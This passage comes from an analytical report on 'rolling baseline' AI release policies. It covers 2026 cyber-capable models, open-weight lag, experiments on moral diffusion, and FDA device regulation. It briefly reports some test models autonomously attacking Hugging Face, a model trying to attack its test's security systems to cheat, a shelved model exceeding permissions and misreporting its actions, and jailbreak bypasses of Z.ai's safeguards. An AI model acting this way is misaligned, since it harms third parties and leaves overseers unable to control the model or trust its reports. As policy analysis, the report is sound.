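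The most useful part of the study may be its warning that a series of open-weight releases could push the most capable open models to High or Critical without any single large step. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. When they wrote this in August 2025, no model they had tested came near the High threshold in cybersecurity. Within a year, an open-weight model could build working cyberattacks by itself.

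### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Only selected organizations could use it, through the Project Glasswing program. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

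OpenAI, the first competitor to respond, adopted a similar restriction. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, it was finalizing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's example does not fully explain this decision, because OpenAI already had a pilot program for trusted users in cybersecurity and was about to face a similar problem with its own model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability so far in two models that April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

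Access widened in June. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and one of its product heads said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. On June 22, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialist model for vetted companies and researchers, more capable and "more permissive", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The next day, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the updated model outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

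OpenAI's change is the closest either company came to loosening its safeguards soon after a rival's release. It is weak evidence for the permission charge, because OpenAI still screened the users and described the change as help for authorized security work. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since Anthropic's standing with the US government was unsettled at the time and both companies wanted to supply the people who defend networks.

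By contrast, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it let selected security partners use it during the delay. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

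Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, a rival's model. Z.ai did not cite Mythos to claim that its own model added little risk. It argued that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. An incident in July gives this argument some support. When OpenAI's test models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's models refused to help with its defense, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead.

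Z.ai spent two weeks on its safeguards, but in simulated tests Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had reason to publish an unflattering result. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment twelve days earlier.

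Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, but seems to have added most of the danger. Hardly any attackers could use Mythos Preview, while anybody could download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors. A rolling baseline would attribute this increase to Z.ai only if the assessor accounted for the restrictions on Mythos Preview.

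### Astra

Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 raised the question of whether other developers would use the model as a reason to relax. Three days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available. OpenAI was delaying a model of its own at the time.

The delay had begun with the attack on Hugging Face. Several models that OpenAI was testing had planned and carried out the attack on their own. OpenAI learned of it about a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). The company stopped some of its training for two weeks to isolate its research systems better and monitor them more closely. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Responding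 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to pause any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many research projects also had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, and the largest training run did not restart until August 28.

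On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

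OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI published three posts about the delay, on August 7, August 18 and September 1, but did not name a rival's model or invoke the adjustment clause in any of them. It might have been able to invoke the clause, since by the end of August GLM-5.3 was arguably the kind of poorly safeguarded rival the clause describes. OpenAI tightened its safeguards anyway, as it says it has done with every launch since February, when it first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity.

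This is limited evidence of OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI could hardly have "rigorously" confirmed how weak Z.ai's safeguards were by September 1, because CAISI and Anthropic did not publish their assessments until later that month. Astra was also probably well ahead of GLM-5.3, so weaker safeguards would have raised the total risk, and the clause forbids a meaningful increase. A model that only equaled GLM-5.3 would have been a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

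OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its models had just attacked another company, and its framework required stronger safeguards at the Critical level. The US government was working out how to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI told it about the delay in advance. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a second incident would have hurt those sales.

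OpenAI went further on September 28, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into its products in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One test measured whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done.

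Jain was comparing the model with OpenAI's own previous release. This baseline also moves, but here it became stricter, because GPT-6 Astra had behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the most carelessly released rival, the model would probably have passed. The protection lasts only while the company keeps improving, though, since one bad release would lower the standard for the next.

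OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for weeks, so the company gave up an upgrade but kept its place in the market. That was a smaller sacrifice than the lone pause Anthropic argued against when it revised its policy in February. But Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November. So the two companies whose policies most explicitly allow for careless rivals both held models back in the second half of 2026, when they could have cited a careless release.

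The reasons developers publish are an incomplete record, and delaying a release for safety is good publicity. According to a comparison by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two days before Astra came out. Competition may have influenced when OpenAI decided that its safeguards were ready, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### How long the first developer stands alone

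A first mover carries the burden of a rolling baseline only until somebody catches up. Other companies with closed models can do so within weeks. OpenAI's updated cyber model was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks 76 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as the Preview. How long open-weight models take to catch up matters more for a baseline, because a closed model's developer can still repair its safeguards or withdraw it.

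In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a given score and the release of weights for each major open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on that date.

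| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | General ability | 71 days at release | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General ability | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release | Raschka |

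The research group Epoch AI arrives at a similar figure with its own index, an average of four months since January 2026.

The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The British government's testers had found a somewhat shorter lag for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found it similar in cyber ability to a closed model released four months earlier.

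AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early to mid-2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

An open model that only catches up with existing models can still add risk, because it may be cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Attackers who could not afford many attempts with the first mover's model may be able to afford them with a follower's.

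The same companies will probably keep reaching new abilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. As chips and training methods improve, a given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the biggest spenders get more for their money, so they reach the next ability while others are still catching up.

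If that is right, a rolling baseline would repeatedly put the burden on a few rich companies. Most followers would be behind because they had less computing power, and few because they had chosen to wait for a lighter burden or to build safeguards. Pilz and colleagues make the unrealistic assumption that each developer's spending stays constant, though they note that leaders have kept increasing theirs. They also expect leaders to use their advantage for defense, much as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing. They doubt that this works for every danger, since even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

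These lags also roughly indicate how long a leader can spend on precautions before an open model catches up. OpenAI's 27 days were less than half the shortest lag in the table, so the company could take them with little fear that an open model would overtake Astra. A safety project that needed eight months would outlast all of the recent lags, and anyone could download a similar model by the time the leader finished.

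### Models that only their developers can use

All these figures count from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Astra, for example, existed by early August at the latest, but customers first got it in September. The first developer's true lead is therefore longer than the published one, by an amount outsiders don't know.

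Whether an unreleased model counts as "already available" for a rolling baseline depends on the risk. For misuse it barely counts, since an attacker would have to steal it, but a model that acts against its developer's wishes is dangerous as soon as it can run code. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI system, which Forlini reports played a key role. OpenAI never named the model and has since deactivated it. The company accepts the distinction between the two risks, and says that the danger of unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as to release.

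Models with restricted access fall in between, and they can even make the baseline safer. If defenders use Mythos Preview to find and repair a flaw, GLM-5.3 cannot exploit it, provided the repair reaches users in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

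A developer can also avoid being counted as the first mover by keeping its model secret. For example, A might finish a dangerous model in May and use it only internally. If B released a similar model in August with weak safeguards and A released its own in September, the public record would show that B went first. B would be held responsible for the whole increase in misuse risk, and A would get the follower's discount, although A was three months ahead and may have profited from its model in the meantime. Counting A's model from May would not fix this, because B would then get a discount for a model that no attacker could use, and would have to guess what that model could do.

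Someone with access to both companies would have to determine which models existed at what time and who could use them. OpenAI says a model must pass a separate alignment evaluation before internal use begins, so its staff could still be using a model that it decided was unfit for customers.

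## Laboratory experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

A company that releases a model after a rival may have many motives, so it is hard to tell from real releases how much the thought "this will happen anyway" matters. Economists have isolated that thought in the laboratory by offering people money to do something harmful and varying whether somebody else could do it in their place. On average, people do more harm when they think they are replaceable, but results conflict on whether a moral norm prevents this.

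### Mice and donations

In the best-known test, Falk and Szech (2017, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*) offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to have a healthy young mouse gassed. Anyone who refused got nothing. All participants first watched a video of mice dying this way. Some then decided alone about one mouse, which lived if they refused. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one person agreed, all eight of the group's mice died.

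A person is "pivotal" if their choice changes the outcome. In Falk and Szech's model, people multiply the value they place on avoiding the harm by the chance that they are pivotal, and take the money if they value it more than the result. Someone who values €10 at 3 and the lives of eight mice at 10 would refuse if certain to be pivotal, but accept if the chance were below 30%. A developer makes the same calculation when it discounts its own risk because a rival's model probably makes the harm possible already.

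In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if every member gave up their €10. Some groups decided simultaneously. In others, members decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had chosen.

| Choice | How people decided | Participants | Took the €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% |
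| Killing mice | In groups, simultaneously | 128 | 58.6% |
| Cancelling a donation | Alone | 121 | 39.7% |
| Cancelling a donation | In groups, simultaneously | 120 | 58.3% |
| Cancelling a donation | In groups, one after another | 240 | 72.1% |

People took the money significantly more often in every kind of group than alone. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020), the published version of the study, reports the same effect for the mice.

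Every group that decided about mice lost all eight, but this would almost certainly have happened without the excuse, because one member's agreement was enough. If 46% of people agree when they decide alone, the chance that all eight members of a group refuse is 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. The excuse made more people willing to take part, which matters for AI mainly where each further release adds harm.

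The groups that decided in turn are the closest match to a series of AI releases. Of the 30 people who went first, 43% took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. Of the 57 who came later and found the donation still intact, 26% took it. Once somebody had taken the money, 95% of those who followed did too. Falk and Szech assigned positions at random, so this difference is unlikely to come from differences between the people in each position. It is good evidence that one person's act can lead others to stop holding back.

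However, the excuse was true for those followers. The donation was already lost, so taking €10 did no further harm, and a correctly applied rolling baseline would have attributed no harm to them. An AI developer can rarely be so sure that its own release adds no harm.

People in the groups that decided simultaneously greatly overestimated their own influence. Given how often people donated, the chance that all seven others would donate was about 0.2%, and almost everyone estimated it to be higher. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, after learning that somebody had taken the money, the share of selfish choices rose by 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among people who decided alone. Some people therefore seem to have shown restraint in the first round because they overestimated their influence, and to have abandoned it once they knew more about how others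 had behaved.

Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would normally have gassed them. Participants learned this only afterwards. Compared with the laboratories' usual practice, no participant caused an additional death, and those who refused saved many mice. A participant who knew this beforehand might have chosen differently, although each choice would have had the same consequences for the mouse.

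### When a norm condemns the act

A safety framework can express a norm, for example that no developer should release a model above a certain threshold without strong safeguards. It therefore matters whether the excuse still works against such a norm. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied this in a series of experiments in which a person could turn down a profitable but selfish action, knowing that someone else might take it instead.

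Bartling and Özdemir's working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people did not use the excuse if a social norm classified the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. In the published version (2023), which has the same title, they write more cautiously that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

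The main contrary result comes from *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024). Its experimental markets had five buyers and five sellers, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades earned the buyer and seller more than €1.50 between them, but the last earned them only €0.20.

In one version, each person could trade up to three units, so anyone who refused reduced the total traded. In another, each person could trade all 15 units, so the others could replace anyone who refused. A hundred people took part in each version. In the first version, participants made 78% of the trades that entirely selfish people would have made, compared with 99% in the second. The share who tried to make the least profitable trades, worth €0.20, rose from 32% to 83%.

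The norm hardly changed. After trading, participants in both versions still rated cancelling a donation for €1 as somewhat socially inappropriate on average, even though they had stopped following the norm.

The conflict with Bartling and Özdemir may arise because "somewhat inappropriate" is a weak norm, or because a market, where ten people keep seeing one another trade, puts more pressure on a norm than a simpler choice does. Neither study settles this. AI developers compete in a market, so the result from Ziegler and colleagues seems more relevant to them. It suggests that a norm without enforcement may not hold.

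Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether a few unscrupulous traders were responsible for the result. They formed new groups of people who all had roughly average moral scruples, and these groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. So standards can collapse even when no member of the group is especially reckless, which is more worrying than if the least responsible developer were lowering everyone else's standards.

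To test whether beliefs about others cause the behavior, the researchers gave some traders information from an earlier session in which many people had kept trading, and others information from a session in which nobody had. At the point where the researchers expected the biggest effect, 70% of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44% of the second. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between beliefs and choices, which may arise because selfish people expect others to be selfish. It also means that reports about what competitors are willing to do can themselves lower standards.

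The excuse may also weaken the norm. In a survey experiment by Holzmann (2026), people made consumption choices that traded money for themselves against carbon emissions. Suggesting that others would consume whatever they gave up made their choices more selfish, and made selfish choices seem more common and more acceptable. The suggestion that abstaining would waste resources was an even stronger excuse. A developer that has finished a model after spending heavily on training might find that excuse tempting too.

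Some earlier findings about markets and morals depended on how many times people made the decision. In a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of people agreed to kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, and 76% did so in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect but attributed it to repeated play, because the market participants had made the decision several times and those deciding alone had made it only once. Ziegler and colleagues gave both groups the same number of rounds and still found that markets made people more selfish, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation. Repetition is still relevant to AI developers, who decide about releases every few months.

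### Races with people and with AI models

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, described earlier, involved a race, unlike these experiments. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players never knew how long they had to catch up. The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. Each round, a player earned 0.6 to 2.4 units, depending on both players' choices.

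Unsafe choices made a setback more likely, and a winner who suffered one lost everything, including earnings from earlier rounds. The loser faced no such risk. This may help explain why players who had fallen behind took more chances, since unsafe play could hurt them only if they caught up.

Players copied their opponents fairly strongly. When a player had just chosen safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. But each choice depends on everything that happened before it, so Fernández Domingos and Han do not treat these patterns as proof of causation.

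Players who copied a rival in this game were not using the replacement excuse, because nobody outside the game could get hurt and they had no harm to excuse. The results show how people may respond to competitive pressure, and the mouse and vaccine experiments show how they treat harm to others. AI developers face both at once, but none of these experiments combines them.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

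The best predictor of a player's choice also varied. It was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the size of the risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as having a high tolerance for risk, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading than when last.

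It is unclear how well AI models understand this game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The seven models above, which did not include this one, may have understood more. But the results depend so much on the model and the prompt that AI players are a poor substitute for people in predicting what companies will do.

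Players in both race experiments could always see how far their rivals had come, so the results don't show whether hiding that information would make a race safer. In theory, hiding it could make a race safer or more dangerous, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, because players may compete less if they learn that they are far apart but more if they learn that they are close.

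### From students to companies

The people in these experiments were mostly students or paid online volunteers, and they decided in private for small sums. In the mouse experiment, participants collected their money in sealed envelopes, so even the staff who handed it over didn't know what each person had chosen. An AI company releases a model publicly, under its own name, and may have to defend the decision in court, which should strengthen a norm's influence. But the company may also stand to gain billions of dollars, which should weaken it, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

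Companies can also write their own norms. A framework with a rolling baseline makes the replacement excuse company policy. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, a fixed baseline, which excludes the excuse, should make it less effective. Nobody has tested this directly, since participants in these experiments never received a rule telling them to subtract the harm that others would do.

The mistaken belief that restrained some students may be rarer in companies, because a developer can pay staff to study its rivals. If they correctly find that a rival will release anyway, restraint would seem pointless. The developer may also exaggerate how dangerous its rivals are. Falk and Szech found little sign of such bias in their donation experiment, where 87 outsiders with no stake in the choice made guesses similar to the participants'. But participants could earn €2 for correctly guessing the others'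 choices, while employees have no such reward for concluding that their own company's model would make the difference.

A board's voting rule could strengthen or weaken the excuse. Falk and Szech recommend that organizations give responsibility to individuals instead of spreading it across a group in which one person's consent is enough. On a board that decides by majority, a director can think that the others would approve a release anyway. Giving the director a veto would remove that excuse, though they could still think that another company would go ahead. Ziegler and colleagues describe the evidence from voting experiments as mixed, so a veto alone may not help much.

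Companies also have a better argument than the participants had. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily replace Britain and would have fewer scruples. Anthropic similarly argues that if it stopped alone, careless developers would set the pace. Participants in the mouse and donation experiments could not claim to be keeping out someone worse, because taking the money did nothing to restrain the others. The experiments therefore cannot show that this argument is wrong. But participants did more harm even without it, so a company that uses it may have been willing to go ahead anyway.

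## Evidence from medical devices, air pollution and railways

Regulators in other industries have judged new products against existing ones for decades. Unlike the students in the experiments, the companies had large sums at stake. Some regulators also recorded how long companies waited and how often their products failed.

### Two routes to market for a medical device

Until 1976, companies could sell most medical devices in the United States without federal review. Congress then told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review them, but the agency first had to sort the devices already on sale by risk. In the meantime, a company could sell a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called its predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA requested, explains that Congress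 created this route as a temporary measure.

This shortcut, known as 510(k) after its section of the law, became the main route to market. About 98% of the devices that need review before sale take it, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014). The FDA defines equivalent as "at least as safe and effective as the predicate" and has said that a decision usually takes 90 days. Once cleared, a device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so the baseline rolls forward.

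FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains that the law automatically puts a new kind of device, one with no predicate, in Class III, the class for the highest risks. The company must then either apply for premarket approval, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials, or get the FDA to move the device to a lower class. It can request the lower class through a process called De Novo if the device has low or moderate risk. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* notes that later companies can use a De Novo device as their predicate. They then need only show that their own devices are similar to one whose maker has already paid for the evidence.

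The Institute of Medicine found that the gap between the two routes encourages companies to prefer 510(k), so a company gains by presenting its device as a follower. An AI developer has the same incentive to describe its model as no different from models already available.

The 510(k) route differs somewhat from a rolling baseline for AI, however, because it compares the safety of two devices without subtracting one's risk from the other's. If the predicate injures one patient in a thousand, a follower that also injures one in a thousand can pass, but nobody records its injuries as zero. A rolling baseline can record a follower's risk as zero when its harms overlap with those of the earlier model.

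### How much longer the first device waits

In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) measured the burden on companies that went first with high-risk devices such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves. The data cover 847 FDA-approved devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. They fell into 249 FDA product codes, each of which covers close substitutes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first clear follower, meaning the first one submitted after the pioneer's approval. The comparison adjusted for the company and its experience with the FDA, the medical specialty, the year, and whether the device qualified for faster review.

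Pioneers waited 7.2 months longer than those followers. Stern reports the difference as 34%, though converting the logarithmic model's coefficient exactly gives about 40%. Only the first device in a code had a significant delay, and the second, third and fourth took about as long as later ones. New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with each later place in the queue adding about 2% to the review time.

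Pioneers had their markets to themselves for an average of 3.8 years, and the extra wait equals 16% of that time. Stern roughly calculates that this wait cost them about 8% of a device's lifetime revenue. As in the earlier release game, a burden on the first mover can reduce the value of being first while leaving it well worth having.

However, the followers in this study also needed full premarket approval and could not use 510(k). The 7.2 months therefore show that going first can be slower even when the formal requirements are the same for everyone, so a fixed baseline for AI might still leave the first mover with an extra burden. The figure does not measure the time a company saves by comparing its product with a rival's.

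Stern considered whether the delay arises because reviewers may not understand a new technology or because they may not know what evidence to ask for. To separate these explanations, Stern sorted cardiovascular devices into eight functional groups, such as stents and pacemakers. A device that was first in its product code took 5 to 7 months longer, even after adjusting for whether it was first in its functional group. Being first in the functional group had no detectable effect, but with only eight groups, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months.

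The evidence for the second reason is better. The FDA published four documents setting out what it wanted to see for certain cardiovascular devices, and approvals then became faster. Stern matched the affected devices with similar ones that had no such guidance and estimated that approval times fell by 6.1 months, or 41%. The FDA chose which devices received guidance, so the matching may have missed some differences. Still, the result suggests a way to lighten the first mover's burden in AI. If a regulator published its tests for a dangerous capability before any model had it, the first developer would spend less time finding out what evidence to provide, and the regulator wouldn't have to lower the safety standard for anyone.

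The delay may also affect who goes first. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, small private companies without a larger parent accounted for 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on how Stern defined them. The difference is only marginally significant under two definitions and not significant under the third. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of the study, also reports that small firms are less likely to be pioneers. In AI, the cost of computing power already keeps most small companies from going first, so an extra regulatory burden might have less effect on which companies do.

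Another chapter of the thesis suggests that companies can benefit when a rival goes first. Stern studied votes at 110 meetings of the expert committees that advise the FDA on new products. Committee members with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device. The difference came from members with ties to a competitor of the company whose device was under review, not from members favoring a company that paid them.

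Stern's explanation is that approving the first device makes it easier for the competitor to get its own approved. Preliminary evidence suggests that the tendency was stronger for early devices, as this explanation predicts. But people who work with industry may simply be more optimistic about new technology. If Stern is right, an AI developer asked to review a rival's dangerous model might be too lenient, since it could later cite that model to defend its own.

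### Devices cleared by comparison with faulty ones

510(k) predicates were often cleared through 510(k) themselves, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device that was on sale before 1976. The Institute of Medicine noted that the FDA had never systematically assessed those original devices for safety and effectiveness. It concluded that 510(k) clearance did not establish that a device was safe, and could not do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. The FDA also rejected very few products on the basis of the comparison. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk submissions that the FDA decided in 2005–2007 had new technological features, and the agency found 99.5% of those equivalent to their predicates.

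*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small differences between each device and its predicate, for example in material, power source or the part of the body treated, can add up over many clearances until the latest device has little in common with the first. Researchers have identified this "predicate creep" as one cause of the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes. It closely resembles the accumulation of risk through small AI releases, although a series of small changes can also make a device safer.

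A chain can rest on little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked for public evidence on the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and the FDA's database had no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory testing but gave no results, and none included clinical data. The companies may have submitted more evidence to the FDA privately, but doctors and competitors could not check it.

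Two studies from 2023 tested whether devices authorized on the basis of a faulty predicate are more likely to be faulty themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) started with 156 devices that had Class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 44% of those 127 had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that descended from recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Of the evidence from these industries, this comes closest to measuring the danger of letting a careless product set the standard. But the study doesn't establish whether the followers inherited a flaw or belonged to kinds of device that are hard to make safely.

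*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. Citing at least three predicates with ongoing recalls was associated with a 9.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a recall, but only 0.8% of devices had that many such predicates, and 94% had none. The 44% in the other study is much higher because that study also counted past recalls and covered only devices that had themselves failed.

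The larger study also found slightly more recalls among devices whose newest predicate was more recent. A difference of one standard deviation in the predicate's age corresponded to a difference of 0.8 percentage points in the recall rate. When a predicate has been in use for years, its faults have had time to appear, but a rolling baseline for AI may include a model that is only a few weeks old.

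None of this proves that 510(k) makes patients less safe than full approval would. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. This is probably because more dangerous devices go through the stricter route, so recall rates alone are a poor way to compare the two. Full approval does not eliminate failures, however. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that more than a third of 193 high-risk devices that went through it between 2014 and 2023 had serious recalls.

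Rogers provides better evidence on lighter rules in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of device types that the FDA had deregulated. More companies entered these markets and innovation increased, but severe injuries and other serious events did not become more common. They declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability. Rogers suggests that product standards and lawsuits had partly replaced review before sale. The Institute of Medicine also saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices, though it thought the available data were too poor for confident conclusions and recommended replacing 510(k).

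The comparison with AI is weakest after a product fails. A manufacturer can recall a faulty device and stop further injuries, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. Lawsuits are also a weaker deterrent if the harm is a terrorist attack with damages many times greater than the company could pay.

Still, the law usefully bars a device that the FDA has forced off the market from serving as a predicate, although a voluntary recall does not disqualify it. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, a nonbinding draft from 2023, goes further by favoring predicates that have not been recalled for a design fault. The FDA has since listed the final version as "under construction".

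A rule for AI could similarly exclude from the baseline any model whose developer broke the law or its own safety framework in releasing it. Assessors would then overstate how much risk a follower adds, as they would if they left out open-weight models, but no developer could use another's reckless release to excuse its own.

### A fixed allowance for clean air

In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act to protect places where the air was already cleaner than national standards required. It let pollution there rise above a baseline concentration by a limited amount, called an increment. The ceiling is the baseline plus the increment, or the national standard if that is lower. The increment for the annual average of fine particles is 4 micrograms per cubic meter in most clean areas, but only 1 in large national parks.

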